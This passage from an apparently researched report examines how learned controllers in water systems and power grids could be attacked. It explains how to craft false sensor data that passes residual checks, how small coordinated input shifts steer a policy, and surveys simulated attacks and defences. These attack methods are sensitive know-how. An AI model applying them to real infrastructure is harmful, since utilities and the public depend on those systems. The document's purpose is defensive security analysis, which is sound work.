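The absence says very little about how secure learned controllers are, because so few are in service. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a count by the security vendor Waterfall of 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they fell at random on 100,000 industrial sites, one site each. The chance that a given site suffers one in a year is then 57 in 100,000. If a learned controller made a site ten times as likely to suffer such an attack, the two closed-loop installations described above would together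 expect

2 × 10 × 57/100,000 ≈ 0.011

attacks a year, or about one in 90 years. A clean record so far is what one would see whether learned controllers were ten times as dangerous, equally dangerous or safer. The illustration is crude, since attackers choose their targets and one campaign can hit dozens of sites, but no plausible correction turns a handful of installations into a useful sample.

### What the intruders' access would allow

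Recorded attacks make it more credible that an attacker could get the access that experiments on learned controllers assume. Intruders have falsified the data on operators' screens and rewritten control programs. The FBI reports that they also copied project files from PLCs. This is relevant to the white-box attack that Pan and colleagues conceded might be unrealistic, because that attack requires the policy's parameters. A project file is a conventional controller's equivalent of those parameters, and a parameter file stored on an equally exposed machine would be no harder to copy.

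The analogy has gaps. Changing the number on a screen misleads the operator, but the controller may take its reading from elsewhere. A learned scheduler would also usually run on a server above the PLCs, and access to one does not guarantee access to the other. Most of the July 2026 attacks were also blatant. Locking out the staff takes a few minutes, while steering a policy with small false readings requires the attacker to stay connected, understand the process and keep the readings plausible. Some groups may be learning to do this. According to TechTarget, Dragos has seen several of them mapping control loops and copying configuration files and alarm data from inside plants.

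An intruder who can rewrite a PLC can stop the pump directly, without attacking the learned controller above it. This suggests that the recorded attacks would have turned out the same with or without a learned component, and that a utility should spend its security budget on passwords and disconnecting its PLCs. That is surely the right priority for most small waterworks, which rarely have security staff. The learned controller adds risk where an attacker has less access, for instance to one sensor or a forecast feed, or wants the damage to look accidental. It could also matter once utilities have fixed the simple weaknesses, since attackers would then be limited to whatever access remained.

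A common proposal for protecting a learned controller is a safety filter, a simple component that blocks unsafe commands. If the filter runs on a PLC that an intruder can reprogram, it is no more secure than the shutdown and alarm logic that the Iranian-affiliated group disabled. The NSA lists safety versions of Siemens controllers among the models under attack, so dedicated safety hardware is also a target.

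Recovery would differ too. The FBI advises utilities to compare the program running on a PLC with a known good version, both by eye and with the manufacturer's checking tools, and to make sure a backup is clean before restoring it. An automatic comparison works just as well on a policy's parameter file, provided the utility has a trusted copy and updates it after every retraining. Engineers cannot check the file by eye, though, because two sets of parameters may differ in every number and still be equally safe.

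Utilities survived most of these attacks because people could run the equipment by hand. Ukrainian crews closed breakers, and Plymouth's staff ran its sewage pumps. Staff can lose that skill, as may happen in time at Yokkaichi, and a utility might not discover the loss until it is attacked.

### What the reports miss

Many of the recorded attacks were obvious to the people running the systems. An operator who cannot log in to a pump notices at once, but an altered program that leaves the visible functions working may go unnoticed for months. One organisation found such a program in July only because its sites no longer matched. The FBI lists internet addresses that the Iranian-affiliated group was using from January 2025, more than a year before the earliest disruption that the agencies have dated. The group's activity in between has not been made public.

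Utilities and governments also keep known incidents quiet. Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide* reports that Minnesota law makes individual cyberattack reports nonpublic, and that only four cities had come forward on their own, although more than 30 systems were affected. The FBI did not name the seven states it counted. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) later put the number at a dozen or more, citing unnamed sources. In the British case, the government has withheld the most useful technical fact, which is whether the attack reached the plant's controls or staff disconnected the plant as a precaution.

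Attribution is also uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, citing several US officials, that intelligence agencies consider Iran the likely culprit in Minnesota. The evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot assess it. For an engineer choosing defences, who the attacker was matters less than how they got in, which the agencies have described more fully.

These omissions would be especially likely to hide an attack on a learned controller. If someone fed a pump scheduler false readings so that it wasted a few per cent more electricity, the utility would probably blame the software or the weather. It would have no reason to call the FBI, and might retrain the policy on records that included the false readings.

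## Why a controller can be misled by data that look normal

Control centres compare incoming measurements with one another and reject those that disagree, but a false tank level or line flow may still not set off an alarm, and even a small false reading can have a large effect. Two mathematical results explain why. The first, from power engineering, shows how an attacker can choose false measurements that pass the operator's checks. The second, from research on image recognition, shows how tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Researchers who attack learned controllers in simulation draw on both.

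### How operators check measurements

Every meter has some error, and a grid operator cannot measure everything it needs to know. Operators therefore collect more measurements than they strictly need and use software to find the state of the grid that fits them best. Engineers call this state estimation. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write the relationship as

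z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n unknown quantities, z is the list of m measurements and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. It converts any state into the measurements that perfect meters would report. Power flows in a real grid are not linear, but engineers sometimes use this linear approximation because it is much quicker to solve. The software picks the estimate x̂ for which Hx̂ lies closest to z, giving more weight to more accurate meters.

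The remaining gap, z − Hx̂, is the residual. Ordinary meter error leaves a small residual, and a broken meter usually leaves a large one. The software calculates the residual's length, ‖z − Hx̂‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and raises an alarm if the length exceeds a threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more bad readings but causes more false alarms.

Suppose, for example, that a water tank has three level sensors. The only unknown is the level, and each sensor measures it directly, so H is a column of three ones. The sensors read 2.00, 2.02 and 1.98 metres. If they are equally accurate, the best estimate is their average, 2.00 metres. The residual has entries 0, 0.02 and −0.02, and its length is 0.028 metres. If each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.02 metres, a threshold of 0.06 metres gives about one false alarm in a hundred checks, and these readings pass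 easily.

If an attacker adds half a metre to the first reading, the estimate rises to 2.17 metres and the length of the residual rises to 0.41, about seven times the threshold. The false reading is also the furthest from the estimate, so the software can discard it and continue with the other two.

### Errors that agree with one another

If the attacker adds half a metre to all three readings, they become 2.50, 2.52 and 2.48 metres. The estimate is now 2.50 metres, which is half a metre too high, but the residual still has entries 0, 0.02 and −0.02, so the check gives the same result as it did for the true readings.

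Liu and colleagues prove that this works for any system of the form z = Hx + e. The attacker picks an error c in the state and adds a = Hc to the measurements. The altered measurements are

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

which is what the meters would have reported if the true state had been x + c. The estimate therefore shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the sensor readings, where H is the matrix that converts the system's state into expected readings and c is the error the attacker wants in the estimated state. The estimate shifts by c, so the expected readings also shift by Hc. The two Hc terms cancel when the detector subtracts the expected readings from the received ones, and the difference it checks is unchanged. In the tank, c is 0.5 and Hc adds 0.5 to each reading. Lowering the detector's threshold does not help,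 because any threshold that accepts the true readings also accepts the false ones. In principle c can be any size, although someone would presumably notice a reported level above the tank's rim.

With two of the three sensors falsified, readings of 2.50, 2.52 and 1.98 metres set off the alarm, but the true reading, 1.98, is the furthest from the estimate. Liu and colleagues describe a long-established method that removes the most deviant measurement and estimates again. Here it would discard the true reading and settle on 2.51 metres. The alarm only helps if someone finds out by other means which sensors are wrong.

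In the tank, the attacker needs all three sensors to escape the check entirely. More generally, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct an error that leaves the residual unchanged. On a grid, far fewer may be enough, because each unknown quantity affects only the meters near it. One standard test grid has 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, so m − n is 822, yet Liu and colleagues found an undetectable error that needed only four well-chosen meters. Four were also enough in the four smaller grids they tried. An attacker who controlled a random set of meters needed 30 to 70 per cent of all the meters to have a reasonable chance of constructing such an error.

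Control centres often use non-linear equations, which are more accurate and might expose an attack calculated from the linear ones. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) tested this on real grid-control software running a simulated network. The researchers tried to falsify the power flow on a line, nominally 260 megawatts. When they changed only that reading, the software rejected it once the error exceeded about 30 megawatts. With coordinated changes to seven readings from five substations, the software accepted an error of 150 megawatts. At 200 megawatts the estimator failed to produce an answer, which an operator would notice.

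The attack left some visible signs. A separate program that predicts the effects of component failures raised 27 warnings at the largest error for which the attack succeeded, compared with two before the attack. An operator might become suspicious or try to correct problems that did not exist.

### What such an attack requires

To calculate Hc, an attacker must know H, which changes whenever a crew takes a line out for maintenance or a fault disconnects one. Utilities normally keep this information in their control centres. The attacker must also alter the chosen readings somewhere between the meters and the estimator. Liu and colleagues call both tasks non-trivial. Teixeira and colleagues add that someone with this much knowledge and access could most likely do something more devastating.

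The residual test looks at only one moment, but false readings also have to be plausible over time. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 200 square metres and its pump adds a net 100 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises by half a metre an hour. A half-metre jump between readings taken a minute apart would require 6,000 cubic metres an hour, and a simple check on the rate of change would catch it. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, by Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, builds on this idea. It argues that attackers can hide how they broke in but not the harm they intend, because the false data will eventually disagree with what the physics of the plant predicts. This is persuasive if at least one measurement of the harm is not falsified. An attacker who controls every measurement can make the whole record follow the physics of an imaginary plant, at least until someone inspects the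 real plant.

An attacker who controls too few meters to construct an exact Hc can still hide a limited error within the meter noise that the test allows for. With the threshold at 0.06 metres, the attacker could add about 6 centimetres to the first tank sensor's reading without triggering an alarm, which would move the estimate by 2 centimetres. This would hardly affect a rule that starts a pump at a fixed level, unless the tank was already close to that level, but it could have more effect on a policy that reacts strongly to small changes.

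### Small changes to many inputs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set out to explain a puzzling failure of programs that recognise images. A change to the pixels too slight for a person to see could make such a program give a wrong label with high confidence. Their explanation starts with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs:

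w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. To raise the output as far as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight by ε and reduces every input that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the output in the same direction, and it rises by

ε(|w<sub>1</sub>| + |w<sub>2</sub>| + … + |w<sub>n</sub>|)

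No other choice within the limit achieves more. A neural network may behave almost linearly for small changes, even though it is not linear overall. The weights are then the slopes of its output with respect to each input at the current observation.

A policy might set a pump's speed, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed), by multiplying each input by a weight of 0.5 and adding the results. If an attacker can shift each input by 0.02, then with 3 inputs the speed can change by 0.02 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.03, which is barely noticeable. With 100 inputs it can change by 0.02 × 100 × 0.5 = 1.0, enough to take the pump from stopped to full speed.

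Random errors of the same size have much less effect because they partly cancel. If each of the 100 inputs is off by 0.02 in a random direction, the speed typically changes by 0.02 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.1, a tenth of what the attacker achieves. With 3 inputs, the typical change is 0.017, more than half of the worst case. A test with random sensor noise therefore gives a fair estimate of the worst case for a controller with few inputs but greatly underestimates it for one with many. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar effect in networks that read handwritten digits. Those trained with random noise still misread 86 to 90 per cent of adversarially altered digits, while one trained on altered digits misread 18 per cent.

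The comparison between 3 and 100 inputs assumes that the weights stay at 0.5. If a designer averaged the 100 sensors instead, each would have a weight of 0.01, and the attacker could move the output by only 0.02. That limit would be the same for an average of any number of sensors. The attacker's effect depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and adding inputs increases that sum only if the existing weights do not shrink to compensate. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, accordingly describes a large number of inputs as a potential cause of the problem.

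Researchers also disagree about whether linearity explains the failure of neural networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined were unusually non-linear in exactly the directions that adversarial changes take. The attack still works on such networks, but the formula then only estimates the largest possible change. The true value could be smaller or larger, and finding a guaranteed limit requires a mathematical proof about the particular network.

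The residual test does little to protect inputs that can't be checked against other measurements. If a system has as many unknowns as measurements, the estimate fits any data perfectly and the residual is always zero. Most of the inputs to the pump policy of Patel and colleagues are electricity tariffs, which no sensor can confirm, though the utility could compare them with its supplier's price list.

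### How feedback damps or amplifies an error

A controller's output changes the plant, and the plant's new condition affects the next measurement. A wrong decision at one step therefore carries over into the next. Let d be the distance between the actual condition of the process and its target, and let u be the push that false data add at each step. In the simplest model,

next d = g × d + u

where g is the fraction of an existing deviation that remains one step later. Its value depends on the plant and the controller together. The table gives the deviation after 20 steps if the attacker pushes only at the first step, and if the attacker pushes at every step.

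| g | One push | A push at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost nothing | 2.0u |
| 0.9 | 0.14u | 8.8u |
| 1 | u | 20u |
| 1.1 | 6.1u | 57u |

Suppose that at each time step the control loop multiplies the existing error by g and an attack adds u. When g is below 1, the loop damps errors, so the error from a brief attack fades and the error from a sustained one levels off at u/(1 − g). When g is 1, errors persist, as in a tank where every shortfall stays because nobody corrects the inflow. When g is above 1, the error from even a single disturbance grows.

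A controller can also cause growing errors by overcorrecting. If the level is 10 centimetres too low and the controller adds 25, the level ends up 15 centimetres too high (g = −1.5), and the next correction is even larger. A policy with steep slopes is therefore risky both because false data change its output more and because its corrections may overshoot.

Damping also fails to protect a plant whose measurements remain false. Suppose the tank is at its setpoint of 2.00 metres, all three sensors read half a metre too high, and the controller removes half of the apparent error at each step. It first receives a reading of 2.50 metres and cuts back the pumping. The real level falls to 1.75, then 1.63, then 1.56 metres, and approaches 1.50, while the displayed level returns to 2.00. The loop is stable and works as designed, but the tank ends up half a metre low, and the operator's screen no longer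 shows the high reading that was the only sign of trouble.

### The argument that learning adds to the danger

Neither theorem is specific to learned controllers. Engineers derive state estimators from physics, and the weighted-sum formula also applies to a linear rule written by hand. The conclusion that a learned controller makes a plant easier to attack requires an additional argument, such as the following.

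1. The learned controller takes in more data, through more connections, than the conventional controller it replaces.
2. Nobody knows a limit on how far its output can move when its inputs change slightly.
3. An attacker can reach those inputs.
4. A conventional controller would have coped with the same false data.
5. Therefore the learned controller lets an attacker do harm that was not possible before.

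The conclusion is only as well supported as the comparison in the fourth premise. If the conventional controller would have failed too, the first three premises describe a weakness the plant already had.

### More inputs, and responses without known limits

A pump policy with 103 inputs takes in more data than a rule that reads one tank, and the extra inputs can make a plant harder to deceive. In the tank example, an attacker facing a single level sensor could have added half a metre to its reading unnoticed. The second and third sensors made a single false reading conspicuous. Teixeira and colleagues found that taking more measurements on their grid increased the number an attacker would have to falsify, although no vulnerable reading became fully protected.

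Additional data can help or hurt security, depending on what they are. A second sensor on the same tank provides a cross-check if software compares the two readings before the policy uses them. A weather forecast or price feed adds a connection but does not confirm any sensor reading. Grid control centres already collect many measurements for state estimation, so a learned grid policy may need no new ones. The concern about additional data is therefore much more convincing for a waterworks that replaces a level rule with a learned policy than for a transmission grid.

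The lack of known limits is partly due to training, which only penalises a policy for breaking physical constraints, as *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) points out. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, says that neural networks often cannot guarantee reliable output on hostile data or on data unlike those in training.

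Goodfellow and colleagues argue that criticizing deep networks for being misled by small input changes is somewhat misguided because, unlike a simple linear model, a deep network can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training example and still gives different answers to different examples. However, training will not necessarily find such a function, and ordinary training does not reward finding one.

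Engineers can also set limits outside the controller on the commands it can give, like the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi. A limit on each command bounds the damage from a single decision. It gives less protection against a long series of permitted commands that all push the system in the same direction, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

Conventional software does not always have simple, well-understood responses either. Grid operators use optimisation programs to decide how much each generator should produce, and the answer can depend heavily on which limits the program includes. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed false data against a simplified program and predicted that a transformer would carry more than its rated power. When they gave the same data to a fuller program with more constraints, the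 power through the transformer did not change, because none of the altered quantities affected a constraint that mattered. An engineer could trace that reason in the program, but tracing one through the parameters of a neural network is harder.

### Reaching the inputs

Intruders have already falsified operators' screens and rewritten control programs, so it is realistic that an attacker could access some measurements. The perturbation formula, however, assumes access to every input. An attacker must alter all 100 inputs at once to move the output of the 100-input policy by 1.0. An attacker who reaches only three can move it by 0.03, the same as in the three-input policy.

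The number of inputs an attacker must falsify can overstate the difficulty of an attack, because many inputs often arrive through the same channel, as a utility's tariffs may. Teixeira and colleagues note that a substation usually gathers its measurements in a single device, so the seven false readings in their attack required access to five devices.

The attacker also needs to know which way to push each input. Chen and colleagues show that an attacker can learn this without the policy's parameters by submitting observations to the policy, slightly raising and then lowering each input, and seeing which way the output moves. In their simulations, the calculation took less than half a second per step.

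To query the controller of a working plant, an attacker has to feed it a false measurement and wait for its next decision, which may move real equipment. Estimating the slopes of a policy with 103 inputs would take 206 queries, two per input. At one decision every 15 minutes, that would take more than two days, during which the tank levels and the slopes would both change. A realistic attacker would therefore want a stolen copy of the policy or a simulator good enough to train a substitute.

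An attacker who can reach the controllers might prefer to send a harmful command directly, as in the recorded attacks. But an intruder on a forecast supplier's server may be able to affect a pump only through the policy that reads the forecast.

### Whether a conventional controller would have coped

The fourth premise is false as a general claim. The attack that Liu and colleagues describe defeats a conventional estimator, and the tank that settled half a metre low had a simple level controller. In *Stealthy deception attacks on water SCADA systems*, Amin, Litrico and colleagues report a test attack on real equipment at the Gignac canal in southern France. They deceived a conventional PI controller, a simpler form of PID controller, and took water unnoticed until the attack ended. According to *Cyber Security of Water SCADA Systems*, a later account that also reports a field test on the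 canal, the assumed attacker knew how the canal behaved, how the fault-detection software was set up, and what signals passed between sensors and controller.

The premise is more plausible if it is limited to small changes spread over many inputs. A conventional controller may cope better with these, because engineers usually know how strongly it responds to each input. In a simulated comparison by Chen and colleagues, such changes reduced average reward by about 1 point for a conventional controller and by about 7 and 13 points for two learned ones. This is the right kind of comparison, but it included only one conventional controller on a simulated grid, so it is weak support for a general claim.

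A fooled controller may do little physical harm, because plants have margins and change slowly. Chu and colleagues tested this on a simulated 2,000-node grid modelled on Texas, whose operator dispatches generators to meet the N−1 criterion. They gave their attacker complete knowledge of the dispatch software. Attacks on the five most heavily loaded lines and transformers caused no overload while all equipment was in service, even when the attacker could misstate demand by 90 per cent.

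Overloads occurred on 8 of the 25 targets the researchers tried, and only if a particular second line also went out of service. Most of the overloads were less than 10 per cent above the limit. One of these attacks required false measurements from almost half the grid. An overloaded line takes time to heat up and disconnect, so operators may be able to fix the outage first. Chu and colleagues note that an attacker who can disconnect lines at will could shut down the system without falsifying anything.

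This is the best evidence that undetected errors need not cause physical damage, but the protection came from cautious dispatch of the grid. If a learned policy replaces the dispatch software, its designers have to provide the same margins. Training a policy to cut costs favors running closer to the limits unless the reward or an outside constraint prevents it.

Inertia also protects some equipment much better than other equipment. If the tank with a floor area of 200 square metres loses a net 100 cubic metres an hour while its pump is wrongly switched off, a false reading that lasts five minutes lowers the water by about 4 centimetres. An attacker would have to keep up the deception for four hours to lower it by two metres. Cárdenas and colleagues observe that how quickly a control system must respond depends on the speed of the process. How long an attacker must stay hidden depends on it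 too. Opening a breaker redirects power almost instantly, so an attacker may need only one wrong action from a policy that can switch lines.

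## Simulated attacks on learned grid controllers

Researchers have attacked learned controllers on simulated power grids to estimate how much damage such attacks would do, which theory alone cannot establish. In some experiments the attacker disconnects power lines, and in others it falsifies the measurements the controller receives. The experiments with false measurements are better for testing whether learning adds to the danger, because losing a line is a problem for any controller, while a slightly false measurement may only be a problem for one that overreacts to it.

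### The contests and their simulator

Many of the controllers come from the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which Pan and colleagues drew on. RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, organised the competitions. Their simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps. At each step the controller can adjust generators, rearrange lines or do nothing.

The simulator then calculates the new power flows. It disconnects lines that stay overloaded, as protective relays would. A run ends in a blackout when the lines still in service cannot supply the demand. In the 2020 contests, a controller completed a scenario if it lasted 864 steps, or three simulated days.

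Researchers are still developing learned controllers for power grids. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) proposes a controller inspired by AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses three simulated grids. The largest has an opponent that represents malicious or extreme events, so any controller tested on that grid faces something like an attack.

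### An attacker trained to cut lines

In 2021, Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, rewarding it for lowering the grid controller's reward. The attacker could disconnect at most one line every 50 steps (about four hours) and could choose from only about a sixth of the lines. The main tests used a part of the 118-node grid that has 36 substations and 59 lines. The targets included the winners of two 2020 contests, called the KAIST and PARL agents in the paper. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout.

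| Controller and grid | No attack | Random cuts | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14 nodes | 813 | 343 | 160 |
| KAIST, 36 substations | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| PARL, 36 substations | 864 | 104 | 7 |

On the larger grid, the KAIST controller kept the power on for about 61 hours without an attack and for about three hours under attack. In most runs, the trained attacker needed only one cut to cause a blackout.

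Cutting lines at random was enough to cause most of this damage. On the larger grid, the KAIST controller lost 683 steps to random cuts, 97 per cent of the 703 it lost to the trained attacker. The attacker's training mattered more against the PARL controller, which lasted nearly 15 times as long under random cuts as under the trained attack. But a controller that fails within five hours when lines go out at random is not robust enough for a real grid, even if nobody attacks it.

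Real transmission operators plan for the loss of a line under the N−1 criterion, which the simulated grids did not meet. Pan and colleagues found that losing some lines caused an immediate blackout, and removed those lines from the attacker's options. They expect their results to hold for real grids because the simulated ones are approaching real size. However, spare line capacity probably matters more than the number of substations, and a grid run with normal margins might withstand the loss of one line much better.

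The black-box attack used attackers trained on one controller against others. The KAIST controller fell from 790 steps to 18, but this result overstates the attack's strength because the attacker had been trained on the same type of controller. An attacker trained on the Nanyang agent, which had come third in one of the contests, reduced the KAIST controller to 118 steps, and one trained on a much weaker baseline reduced it to 444. An outsider could therefore do serious damage without a copy of the policy, but would need a good substitute to train the attacker on.

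Because the attacks transferred, Pan and colleagues conclude that their attacker had learned which lines are critical rather than exploiting quirks of one policy. This is plausible, but it weakens the case that the controllers are vulnerable because they are learned. If a line is critical because of how the grid is built, losing it would also hurt a conventional controller, which they did not test.

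The results also suggest that contest scores are a poor guide to security. Without an attack, the Nanyang controller lasted 451 steps and the KAIST controller lasted 790. Against the attacker trained on the KAIST controller, the Nanyang controller lasted 98 steps and the KAIST controller lasted 18. Pan and colleagues suggest that the Nanyang controller may be harder to attack because it combines two policies and picks whichever it expects to do better.

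### False measurements in voltage control and line switching

Chen and colleagues, also in 2021, falsified the controller's data by about 5 per cent without altering the grid. Their main task was voltage control, in which the controller adjusts generators and batteries to keep voltages and line flows within limits. They attacked two learned policies, trained with the common methods PPO and A2C, and a conventional model predictive controller, which uses a simplified model of the grid to calculate the best settings. The reward penalises energy losses, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits, so values closer to zero are better. The table gives the average reward over 200 test cases on a 39-node grid.

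| Controller | True data | Random errors | Errors chosen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Learned with A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| Learned with PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |

With true data, the A2C policy performed as well as the conventional controller, but the chosen errors reduced its reward by more than six times as much as they reduced the conventional controller's. The gap is too large to be due to chance in which cases were tested. However, the comparison includes only two learned policies, and one may not have learned the task well, since random errors improved its average reward. Chen and colleagues also do not say whether they designed a separate attack for the conventional controller. If they reused false data designed to mislead a learned policy, the conventional controller had an easier test.

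They also used false data to make a learned policy on a six-node grid charge a battery during peak demand, which overloaded a line for more than eight hours of a 24-hour test. The simulated line evidently had no relay to disconnect it. The attack affected some of the controllers' actions more than others. On the 39-node grid, for example, the active power settings at two generators hardly changed.

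The test on the L2RPN task is much less informative because the learned controller was not competent even without an attack. It survived only about 18 steps, or an hour and a half, and false data cut that to five steps.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a published L2RPN controller on the 14-node grid, in runs of up to four weeks. One simulated attacker, using a method adapted from Chen and colleagues, could alter every reading by up to 10 per cent at every step. The controller still kept more than 90 per cent of its normal reward and survival time and changed fewer than two decisions in a thousand. This suggests that the effect of small errors depends heavily on the policy.

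A second attacker learned by trial and error when to attack and which readings to change. It altered about 53 decisions in a thousand, and both survival time and total reward fell below 30 per cent of normal. The attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple range check might catch. Tjhay and colleagues do not report how much of the damage came from these crude changes and how much from better timing.

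Tjhay and colleagues also measured resilience, or how well the grid recovers from an attack. They compared the grid's state at each step with what it would have been without the attack. After the second attacker disturbed it, the grid took an average of 1,057 steps, or nearly four days, to get as close to its undisturbed state as it ever did. After random faults, it took about a day.

### Wrong decisions that matter and wrong decisions that don't

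An attacker can change almost all of a learned controller's decisions without doing much harm. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) reports attacks on a learned policy that charged and discharged a simulated building's battery to reduce the electricity drawn from the grid. The simulation used real weather and demand data from California. Without an attack, the policy cut consumption to 88 per cent of its level without a controller. Attacks that changed about 99 per cent of the policy's decisions raised consumption only to between 91 and 93 per cent of that level, because most of the new decisions differed little from the old ones.

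The researchers did more harm when they tried to make the battery charge when it should discharge and discharge when it should charge. They then made the false changes smaller until a statistical test could not distinguish the altered data from real readings. This stealthier attack raised consumption by nearly 10 per cent for a policy that could choose any charging rate, but by only 3 per cent for one that had to choose among 20 fixed rates. Small errors often don't change which fixed rate such a policy chooses. The restriction barely reduced normal performance, so it may be a practical way to protect other controllers too.

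Even after the 10 per cent rise, the building used slightly less electricity than it would have with no controller. Its daily peak demand rose more, by 27 per cent of the uncontrolled level. One building's peak would not strain a grid, but an attacker who raised the peaks of many buildings at once might.

Attacks can do much more harm in an emergency. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (Wan, Zeng and Sun, 2022) studied load shedding, which disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid. The learned policies received voltages and remaining demand from a few points on a simulated 39-node grid and could shed load at three of them. After a fault, the voltage had to recover to 95 per cent of normal within four seconds.

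The attacker had one policy's parameters and chose false readings that pushed it towards shedding no load. Voltage was then below the recovery standard 27 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent without an attack. Existing attacks that altered the readings by the same average amount, but did not target a particular action, raised the figure only to 0.9 per cent. The fastest attacks took a few thousandths of a second to calculate, well within the four-second deadline.

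Wan and colleagues also used the false data calculated for this policy against two policies trained by other methods. The share of time below the standard rose by an average of 27 percentage points for one and 15 for the other. They did not attack a conventional load-shedding scheme, although a simple relay that sheds load at low voltage could also fail to act if its reading were a few per cent too high.

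### Training a controller against attacks

Adversarial training exposes a controller to attacks while it is still learning. Pan and colleagues trained the KAIST controller normally, then continued its training against their line-cutting attacker. They took the worst of three evaluations as the score. Under attack, the controller's survival time rose from 46 steps (about 4 hours) to 333 steps (about 28 hours). Without an attack, it rose from 738 steps to the full 864.

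The choice of attacker in training mattered. Training against random cuts did not prepare one controller for the trained attacker, against which it lasted only 24 steps, fewer than a controller with no adversarial training.

The result for the hardened controller also depends on the attacker. Pan and colleagues kept the attacker fixed while they trained the controller, and left the case where both sides keep adapting for later work. A new attacker trained against the hardened controller might find other lines to cut.

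*ROAM* (2026) shows that a learned grid defense can perform worse against a more capable attacker. Its policies repeatedly change the grid's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. On a 14-node grid, one policy did 2.6 times worse on one performance measure against a fully trained, adaptive attacker than in the standard test.

The most complete defense so far is in voltage control. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, simulated a 123-node local distribution network with 20 solar installations. Their attacker knew the policy's parameters and falsified the voltage readings. In 50 simulated days, an ordinary learned policy allowed 650 voltage violations without an attack and 5,437 under the strongest one. A policy trained against that attack allowed none when attacked the same way, and its reward without an attack was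 slightly better than the ordinary policy's.

A policy trained against a weaker, single-step version of the attack allowed no violations under that version but 257 under the stronger one. Chung and Zhang tested only these two closely related attacks, so their results don't show how the hardened policy would perform against a different kind.

The attacks were also fairly crude. Each false reading could be off by up to 10% of the nominal voltage, while the permitted range is only within 5% of nominal. A normal voltage could therefore appear on an operator's screen as a serious violation. A policy that withstands such large errors may well withstand subtler ones, but the study would be more relevant to attacks by a careful attacker if it had tested them too.

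Their experiment also shows why reward is a poor measure of physical harm. On the ordinary policy, the weaker attack lowered the reward more than the stronger one but caused only 3,000 violations. A security test that reported only reward would have wrongly ranked the weaker attack as more harmful.

Broda-Milian and colleagues found that adversarial training in the simulated building reduced the losses from every attack but made the battery policy worse in normal use. Under some attacks, the adversarially trained policy still consumed more electricity than the ordinary one, so they don't generally recommend the training against their white-box attacks in this setting. They suggest that it may be worthwhile for a hydroelectric plant or a large energy store, where an attack would matter more.

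It is unclear why the training improved normal performance in two studies and harmed it in the third. Attacks may give a controller useful practice if its ordinary training covered too few difficult situations. A controller that has already learned its task well has less to gain, and preparing for false readings may make it too cautious when its readings are correct.

Another defence leaves the policy unchanged. Wan and colleagues replaced the newest reading with the recent reading that differed from it most, assuming that an attacker would mainly alter the newest. When applied throughout a test, this defence reduced the share of time below the voltage standard to under 5 per cent. They discuss how an attacker who knows about the defence might respond, and expect it to hold, but do not report testing this. Such an attacker might also alter the older readings, so the defence should be tested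 against one before anyone relies on it.

### The access and the safeguards these studies assume

The studies of learned controllers differ in what the attacker changes and what it has to know.

| Study | Task | What the attacker changes | What the attacker has | Same attack on a conventional controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Line switching | Disconnects lines | The policy, or a substitute | No |
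| Chen and colleagues | Voltage control, line switching | Readings, by about 5% | Answers from the policy | In voltage control only |
| Wan and colleagues | Load shedding | Voltage and load readings | The policy, or a substitute | No |
| Broda-Milian and colleagues | Building battery | Readings and forecasts | The policy, or its past inputs and actions | No |
| Tjhay and colleagues | Congestion on lines | Readings, by up to 10% or without limit | Answers from the policy | No |
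| Chung and Zhang | Voltage control | Voltage readings, by up to 0.1 | The policy | No |

Cutting lines is a realistic attack, since intruders in Ukraine opened breakers on a working grid. But intruders with that access could cause a blackout more directly and would have no reason to stop at one line every four hours. The limit makes the experiment informative about the controller.

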